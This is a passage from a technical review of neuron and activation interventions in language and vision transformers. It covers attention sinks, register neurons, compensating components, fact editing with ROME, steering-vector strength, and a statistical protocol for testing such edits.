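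Two further experiments fit the original interpretation. In the first, Jin and colleagues gave the models false statements, such as that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. The unedited models gave the answer that matched their training about half the time. Models with the large values disrupted gave that answer clearly more often, as one would expect if they were ignoring the false statement. The second experiment compared ways of storing a model at lower numerical precision. Two methods that protect large values preserved performance on both kinds of task. A third method, which does not protect them, reduced the model's accuracy by about a quarter on mathematics but only a little on facts. The main practical use of the finding is to protect these values during compression, since disrupting them does not improve a model.

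### Patching a neuron behind attention sinks

When asked to repeat a word such as "poem" many times, some language models eventually stop and write unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this failure to the MLP neurons that turn the first token into an attention sink.

Their explanation starts with the first attention layer. The first token can attend only to itself, so the layer's output there is that token's value vector. After a long run of identical tokens, a head averages many copies of the same value and gets almost the same result. If k other tokens come before n repetitions, their influence is at most proportional to k/n, so it shrinks towards zero as the run grows. RoPE does not prevent this, because it changes the attention weights and not the values. The next layers therefore process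 the repeated token like a first token and turn it into another sink.

To find the neurons responsible, Yona and colleagues ranked MLP neurons by how much they added to the residual stream at the first token, then set the top candidates to zero. They kept the neurons whose removal greatly shortened the residual vectors of both the first token and the repeated tokens.

| Model | Repetitions needed | Layer | Sink neurons |
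|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 450 | 2 | 7003 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,000 | 1 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 1 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | 1 | 7310, 8572 |

Removing these neurons would also remove the normal sink, so the proposed patch for LLaMA-2 leaves neuron 7890 unchanged at the first token and reuses its value from the second token at every later token. In the published code, the patch changes only one of the two factors that a gated neuron multiplies. The patch relies on the second token being ordinary, which is reasonable if every prompt begins with a special marker. Without a marker, if a prompt began with the same word twice, the second token would look exactly like the first, and the patch would copy a sink's value to the rest of the text.

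Yona and colleagues show examples in which the patched model keeps repeating the word, but they do not report how often the patch works. They also measure side effects on five standard benchmarks. LLaMA-2's scores changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 percentage points. LLaMA-1 lost 1.83 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and changed little on the other benchmarks. All five of Mistral's scores fell, by 0.48 to 1.11 points. These drops are small, but because they occur on every test, they look more like slight damage from the patch than chance.

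*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) independently supports the link between early MLPs and sinks. Removing an early MLP's entire output at the first token of Llama 3 8B prevented sinks from forming in any later layer. However, the paper also reports that the large activations develop in more than one stage in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, so patching one neuron might not be enough in those models. Even in LLaMA-2, the explanation does not account for why some tokens, including "dust", do not become sinks when repeated.

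### Moving the activity of register neurons

Vision transformers have a similar problem. These models divide an image into patches, treat each patch as a token, and add a token called CLS to collect information about the whole image. In some of them, a few patches of plain background have very long residual vectors and attract much of the CLS token's attention, which leaves meaningless bright spots in the attention maps. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) solved this by training models with extra blank tokens, called registers, so that the long vectors form there instead of in the patches. But this requires retraining the model from scratch.

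Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, achieved much the same result without training. In OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, the long vectors appear after the MLP of layer 6. They averaged each earlier MLP neuron's activation over the affected patches and selected the ten neurons with the highest averages. For DINOv2, a larger model, they selected 45. They call the selected neurons register neurons.

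The intervention takes each register neuron's highest activation anywhere in the image, copies it to a chosen token and sets the neuron to zero everywhere else. The long vector and the CLS token's attention then move to the chosen token. Jiang and colleagues also chose several patches at once and arranged the bright spots in the shape of a heart. In two controls, moving the activity of randomly chosen neurons had little effect, and so did giving random neurons the same high activations as the register neurons. The effect therefore depends on the register neurons' output vectors, which have unusually large entries in a few residual channels.

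To clean up the attention maps, they added one blank token outside the image and moved the activity there. This helped DINOv2 find the main object in an image without labelled examples, a task that depends on clean maps. On one collection of photographs, its success rate rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers. OpenCLIP hardly gained (30.8% to 30.9%), probably because its value vectors already suppress much of the noise. Performance on ordinary image classification stayed the same in both models.

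Jiang and colleagues also used the neurons to protect CLIP, a related model, against misleading words written on objects. They masked the text by moving the long vectors onto it, which lowered the share of images that fooled the model from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the text worked equally well.

Setting OpenCLIP's register neurons to zero, instead of moving their activity to an added token, reduced its accuracy at classifying images without task-specific training from 71.3% to 55.6%. Giving each attention head a constant extra key and value, averaged from the added token over 1,000 images, restored accuracy to 71.3%. The model needs something for these heads to attend to, but it doesn't have to be an image patch, and its content can be the same for every image.

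Someone searching for neurons with clear descriptions would probably have missed register neurons, because they do not respond to any particular kind of object. Jiang and colleagues note that one cannot find them by correlating activations with what an image shows.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Unit changed | Evidence for the link | Benefit | Side effects | Transfer across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
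| Yu and colleagues | One residual channel | Good: shifting the channel at one pair redirects attention to it, but no random-channel control | Up to 15.2 points on retrieval | Some loss at the beginning of the prompt; MMLU nearly unchanged | Seven of eight models improved on retrieval; one lost 17.1 points |
| Jin and colleagues | Largest query and key coordinates | Strong for importance, weaker for a specific role in using context | None directly; helps with compression | Repetitive text and failure on most context tasks | Similar damage in three RoPE models; pattern absent without RoPE |
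| Yona and colleagues | One or two MLP neurons | Good for sinks; only examples for the repaired behaviour | Not quantified | −1.83 to +0.97 points on benchmarks | Similar neurons in four models, with different numbers |
| Jiang and colleagues | 10 to 100 MLP neurons | Strongest: the effect moves to any chosen token, and two random controls fail | 16 to 22 points on object discovery in DINOv2 | Almost none if the activity moves to an extra token | Search works in several vision models, but the benefit varies |

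The type of unit predicts success less well than one might expect from the theory. Residual channels have no privileged basis, yet Yu and colleagues found a useful channel in most models, perhaps because of the alignment during training that Elhage and colleagues observed. How closely the experiment imitates the intended use is a better predictor. Moving a long vector to a chosen patch, or attention to a chosen pair, tests control directly, whereas the replacements by Jin and colleagues show only that the model needs the large coordinates.

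In both cases that involve sinks, the successful intervention preserved the sink. Yona and colleagues left the first token alone, and Jiang and colleagues provided another token to serve as the sink. This fits the evidence that massive activations in language models work as constants.

Setting these activations to zero can harm some models much more than others in the same family. When Owen and colleagues did this in three Gemma 3 models, perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 6.9 to 172 in the 4-billion-parameter model, but only from 9.8 to 10.2 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 5.49 to 5.52 in the 12-billion-parameter model. They found no clear indicator of which models would be affected.

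The procedures for finding units therefore transfer much better than the units themselves. Finetuned versions of the same model are a partial exception, since they sometimes share a unit. Yu and colleagues scaled channel 2393 in both LLaMA-2-7B and Vicuna 7B, but by a factor of −1 in the first and 0 in the second. For the 13B versions, they list different channels, 4283 and 4923. Someone who finetunes a model after finding a useful unit would have to at least choose the scaling factor again, and perhaps repeat the whole search.

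## How neuron interventions fail and which checks reveal it

Retrieval accuracy fell when Yu and colleagues scaled a channel in LLaMA-2-13B, and the failure was easy to see because they measured retrieval directly. Other failures are easier to miss. A model may behave almost normally after someone removes an important neuron, and an edit may work on every prompt its designer tried but fail on most others.

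### When other components compensate

Removing an important component can do less damage than expected. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this on Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, with 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer's attention, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when one replaces the output with its value on another prompt and recomputes all later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers lose an input too.

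Two responses explain the difference. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was removed, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that directly adds 1 to the logit would appear to add only 0.3 in an ablation test. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that switches off units at random, but DeepMind had trained this model without it.

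Removing attention heads from GPT-2 small can have little effect even when they matter, because other heads can compensate almost completely. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied task in which the model is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three heads help produce the correct name, whose logit is on average 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Removing all three changes this margin by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' individual effects would suggest.

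#### Dormant backups or constant counterweights

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components are active all along and push against the main signal. They gave four models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the asserted fact, and asked whether each was true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons and measured how much each later unit then contributed to the correct answer. Within the natural range, the result was close to a straight line:

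contribution of a later unit ≈ own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal. It is 1 in the unedited model, 0 when the neuron's value is halfway between its values for the two statements, and −1 when the neuron has its value for the opposite statement. "Own" is what the unit contributes from other sources, and γ is a fixed slope. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the unit contributes −2 in the unedited model, +1 when the signal is gone and +4 when it is reversed. Someone who compared only the first two numbers would think that the unit had changed its behaviour to compensate for the lost signal, although the same formula gives all three.

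Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights, meaning γ was negative. Ahmad and colleagues had picked units whose output vectors promote or suppress words about truth, so the share of counterweights among all units could be quite different. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two new strengths with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. In the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. The evidence from current architectures covers only true-or-false questions with a one-word answer.

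The dispute affects which test to use. A counterweight responds in proportion to changes in the main neuron, so a small change is enough to reveal it. A dormant backup would not respond until the main components had lost most of their effect, so only a full removal would reveal it. Until researchers settle the question, it is safer to try both tests.

The same work gives a reason why ablation results are noisy. If m is the average of a neuron's values on the two statements and Δ is its value on the opposite statement minus its value on the current one, setting the neuron to v gives a strength of

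λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

If a neuron's value is 2 on a statement and −2 on its opposite, setting it to zero gives a λ of 0 and removes exactly the difference between true and false. If the values are 3 and 1, λ is −2, and the change is one and a half times as large as swapping in the opposite statement's value. If they are 3 and 2.5, λ is −11. Setting the neuron to zero on every prompt can therefore mix very different interventions in a single experiment.

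#### How to detect compensation

A direct effect much larger than the total effect is the first sign of compensation. To find the components responsible, Gong and colleagues remove the main set and then measure every other component again:

growth = effect of removing a component after the main set is gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

Ranking heads by this growth separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model. Measurements of one unit at a time in an intact model provably cannot always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a component that does nothing. The control used 16 sets of three heads, chosen from 5,000 random sets as the best matches to the real set in damage, change in output and depth. Removing those sets instead gave an AUC of 0.40, so the backups respond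 to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

Gong and colleagues tested only attention heads. A model has far more MLP neurons than heads, and removing each neuron twice would take too long. But on heads, taking the difference between Kramár and colleagues' gradient estimates before and after the removal did almost as well (0.938), so this may be practical for neurons.

#### Layers that undo each other

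Compensation can also weaken an intervention that adds something. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The cosine similarity between the two additions averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. If both vectors are equally long, −0.2 means the second layer cancels a fifth of the first layer's addition. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's addition, the next layer's correction changed with it.

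They suggest that this helps explain why steering often needs very large additions. That is plausible, but they studied the output of whole layers, and the next layer fully cancels some directions while reinforcing others. A particular neuron's output vector could fall into either group. To find out, one can subtract the unedited model's residual vector from the edited model's at each later layer and measure how much of the difference still lies along the output vector. GPT-2, an older model, shows no such correction, so an intervention that works there may be weaker in a newer model.

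### When units interact

The backup heads are one case of interaction, in which two changes together do more or less than the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = effect of changing A and B − effect of changing A − effect of changing B

Two MLP neurons in the same layer add their output vectors to the residual stream independently, so they can interact only later, when the total affects a normalisation, a softmax or another neuron. If the neurons are in different layers, changing the earlier one can also change the later one's input.

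Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, measured interactions in GPT-2 small on the same kinds of gender-bias test that Vig and colleagues used. Interactions between two attention heads in layers 6, 8 and 9 ranged from −0.0004 to 0.0048, which is small compared with the effect of about 0.11 for the best tenth of all heads. Interactions between two whole MLP layers ranged from about −37 to +11, which is substantial compared with the average total effect of 112 that Vig and colleagues found for changing the profession word.

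Both studies measure a proportional change in a ratio of probabilities, so part of the apparent interaction may again come from the measure itself. Using the logarithm of the ratio avoids this.

Yan and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing a set of units. The usual method ranks units by their individual effects and takes the top ones. The other, a gradient search, gives every unit a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts all the weights together and gradually pushes each one towards 0 or 1. For attention heads in GPT-2 small, the gradient search hardly improved on ranking. It helped much more for single entries of the MLP layers' output vectors, which Yan and colleagues call neurons. With 5% of these entries in GPT-2 medium, the set chosen by ranking had an effect of 103 and the set chosen by gradient search had an effect of 68 million.

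This effect is far larger than that of changing the word itself, so the search has probably found a combination of activations that no real text produces. Selecting units jointly is a good way to find a powerful intervention, but the size of the effect does not show that those units normally work together.

Someone who already has a set of neurons needs to test the whole set at the strengths they intend to use. Leaving out one neuron at a time then shows which ones contribute alongside the others and which make the result worse. For 20 neurons, this takes 20 more tests, while testing every pair would take 190.

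### Where a fact is found and where an edit works

One approach to changing a fact in a model is to find where the model stores it and edit there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly.

Causal tracing is a method for locating a fact in a model. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 92% after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.1%. The next step is to restore the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns. ROME is a method for editing a fact. It changes the output weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

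Tracing results did little to predict how well ROME edited a fact at a given layer, which undermines the plan of editing a fact where tracing finds it. At layer 6, ROME's default in this model, the tracing result and edit success had a correlation of −0.13, and in most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

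Tracing had little variation to explain, because ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. However, Hase and colleagues found that tracing also explained little under other measures of success, such as whether an edit carried over to paraphrases. They also tried other methods and goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. On this view, tracing shows where information passes during a normal run, but not where to intervene.

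A successful edit is weak evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, looked for the best possible edit at a given location by adapting methods for training whole models. In their example, the best edits at random locations could be as effective as training the full model.

#### Replies from studies of mechanism

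*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) found that the method used to locate a fact affects how robustly an edit removes it. Methods that look for large direct effects on the logits tend to find the components that turn a fact into an answer after the model has recalled it. If someone edits only these, the model may still give the fact when the question is in another format, and further training can restore the fact. Edits to the components that look up the fact were more robust.

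Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, confirm that tracing is a poor guide to editing, but attribute this to the narrow focus on MLP weights. They expect an account of the whole circuit, including attention, would help people control a model, but they do not demonstrate an edit based on one.

In their own experiments on single neurons, Niu and colleagues applied an earlier method for finding "knowledge neurons" to grammar in BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. The method uses integrated gradients to pick two to five MLP neurons per fact, then sets them to zero to suppress that fact. One neuron in layer 9 came up for every noun they tested with "these" or "those". Setting it to zero made plural words less likely, including words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several", so it meets the standards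 of attribution for a plural neuron very well.

An intervention can shift a model's probabilities clearly and consistently without changing its answers, so a test should count changed answers as well as measure probabilities. Removing plural or singular neurons changed the model's choice between a correct and an incorrect word in at most 5.2% of sentences. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which can precede a singular noun but usually comes before a plural one, so the neuron seems to reflect which words occur together more than a rule of grammar. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests in which the same method achieved the intended change between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time.

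Someone who only wants to control the model's behaviour can accept an edit that works in an unexpected place. But tracing alone doesn't show where an edit works best. To find out, they can try the same edit, with the same amount of optimisation, in several other layers and at random locations. If many of these edits work on the original prompt, the best choice is one that also works on paraphrases and leaves unrelated facts unchanged.

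### When strength changes the meaning of a direction

Adding more of a vector can change the kind of effect it has, not just the strength, as with the vector that Hewitt trained for four tasks. This contradicts the assumption that researchers at Anthropic have called "intensity as scaling", which implies that adding twice as much of a neuron's output vector would only strengthen its effect. A related assumption, "composition as addition", is that the sum of two vectors represents both of their concepts at once, which is contradicted by the pair whose sum steered towards an unrelated task.

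A small calculation shows how a network could respond this way. Suppose that three later neurons each do nothing until their input passes a threshold, then respond in proportion. If c is the amount of the vector added, their combined effect on some behaviour might be

max(0, c − 1) − 2 × max(0, c − 2) + max(0, c − 3)

The level of the first behaviour is 0 when the vector's strength is 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and returns to 0 at 3 and above. Other neurons with different thresholds could make a second behaviour peak at 5 and a third at 8. Someone who tested only strengths of 1 and 3 would conclude that the vector has no effect on the first behaviour.

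Hewitt trained the vectors by gradient descent, rewarding the intended responses and penalising departures from the model's usual output. One could object that such vectors are unnatural and reveal little about the directions a model uses. Hewitt replies that averages of activations and autoencoder features are no more natural, that trained vectors steer better than either, and that anyone who relies on the distinction between natural and unnatural vectors should define it precisely.

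The objection is somewhat convincing for MLP neurons, because their output vectors come from ordinary training and not from such a search. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be linear in use. The linear responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured support this for true-or-false questions, but only within the neurons' natural range. The response levelled off once they pushed the neurons past the value for the opposite statement. It is therefore much safer to set a neuron to a strength it reaches by itself than to one several times larger.

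A vector may do something else at another strength, and a dose-response curve for the intended behaviour would not reveal this, so each strength needs a broader evaluation. If a developer has made two edits for separate purposes, they need to be tested together as well as separately, because the model will run with both.

### When the effect does not carry over

An intervention can fail on new prompts because a polysemantic neuron does something else there, or because the model can reach the same answer another way. The *Neuron Persona Library* used only one question, so it could not reveal either problem.

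Whether an edit appears to work can depend on the test prompts. After ROME had changed "dentist" to "lawyer" in GPT-2 XL, Niu and colleagues found that the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. After another edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still called Ottawa the capital when a sentence began with "Ottawa". ROME's success rate on the original wording was between 96% and 100% in these tests.

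Niu and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation that tested the consequences of edits. If an edit changes a man's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should now say that he studied in Boston rather than Dublin. Existing methods succeeded about 90% of the time on rephrased questions but only about 50% on questions like this. An edit that passes a test on paraphrases may therefore have changed how the model completes a phrase without changing its answers about what the new fact implies.

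Later training can also make an intervention fail, although the link between a neuron and a behaviour often survives it. Ahmad and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in the original and instruction-finetuned versions of their four models, and Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning mostly reused neurons' existing functions. The right strength may still change, as it did between LLaMA-2-7B and Vicuna. Corrections between layers also grow during training. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues saw no consistent sign of them after 5% of training, but by 21% they had appeared in the middle layers, and they continued to strengthen and spread. A strength chosen on an early version of a model could therefore be too weak for the final one.

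After a developer tests a model, anyone who has the weights can make the same edits to it that the developer can.

The method for finding a neuron transfers better between separately trained models than the neuron itself. For example, neuron 11065 in layer 18 carried the true-or-false answer in Llama 3 8B, while a pair of neurons in layers 28 and 33 carried it in Gemma 2 9B.

### A test protocol

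The following procedure combines these checks for a neuron, or a small set of neurons, that someone plans to change in a working model.

1. Before any testing, define the intended change, the behaviours that must stay the same, and the largest side effect that would be acceptable. Divide the prompts into three groups: one for choosing neurons, one for setting the strength, and one to use only once, at the end. Keep all versions of the same question in one group.
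2. On the first group, compare direct and total effects. Remove the chosen neurons and rank the remaining components again to find any that compensate.
3. On the second group, measure a full dose-response curve in both directions, beginning well within the neurons' natural range. Record the intended behaviour, unrelated behaviours and some individual prompts at every strength.
4. Repeat the curve with random sets of neurons.
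5. At the chosen strength, test unrelated abilities.
6. Compare the result with a prompt and with finetuning.
7. Run the third group of prompts, including paraphrases, synonyms, reversed questions and questions about consequences.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 whenever the model changes. If the effect has weakened, return to step 2.

The random sets should match the chosen set in number of neurons, in layers, and in the length of the change they make to the residual stream. Most neurons are nearly inactive on most tokens, so doubling the activations of 20 random neurons may barely change the stream, and almost any active set would look better by comparison. Gong and colleagues matched their sets of heads in a similar way. Nineteen random sets are a reasonable minimum, because a chosen set that was no better than the others would still come first among the 20 sets by luck one time in 20.

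Tests of unrelated abilities should include tasks on which the unedited model does well, because a score near chance has little room to fall. Some tasks should be close to the intended change. For instance, a developer who suppresses a plural neuron should check words like "scattered" as well as mathematics. Comparing answers question by question also helps. Suppose a model's score on 500 questions falls by one percentage point because ten correct answers became wrong and five wrong ones became correct. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time, so the drop is weak evidence of harm.

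Comparing a neuron intervention with prompting and finetuning shows whether it is worth the trouble. Each method should get a similar amount of tuning on the same prompts. One can then adjust the methods until they produce the intended behaviour equally well, and compare their side effects. This takes more than a single favourite example, and a broad benchmark, such as the open-ended writing benchmark that Ernst and colleagues used, is a better test. The comparison should also include a trained steering vector, since Hewitt reports that such vectors steer better than averages of activations while preserving text quality.

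#### How much a clean test proves

Suppose that the final test uses 300 prompts and finds no side effects. If side effects occur at a true rate of p, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The rate is therefore unlikely to be above about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no side effects. If one of the 300 prompts shows a side effect, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

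For a widely used model, a limit of 1% would still allow side effects in 10,000 of every million requests.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. If a researcher makes 300 prompts by putting ten names into each of 30 templates, and the name makes no difference, there are only 30 independent tests and the limit is about 10%. Imperfect scoring also raises the limit. If the grader detects only half of all side effects, the limit for 300 independent prompts doubles to about 2%.

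Most importantly, the limit applies only to prompts of the kind tested. Three hundred everyday questions in English cannot bound the rate of side effects in computer code, long documents or other languages, each of which needs its own sample. The limit also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, because an attacker can keep searching for a prompt that breaks the intervention, however rare such prompts are among ordinary requests.
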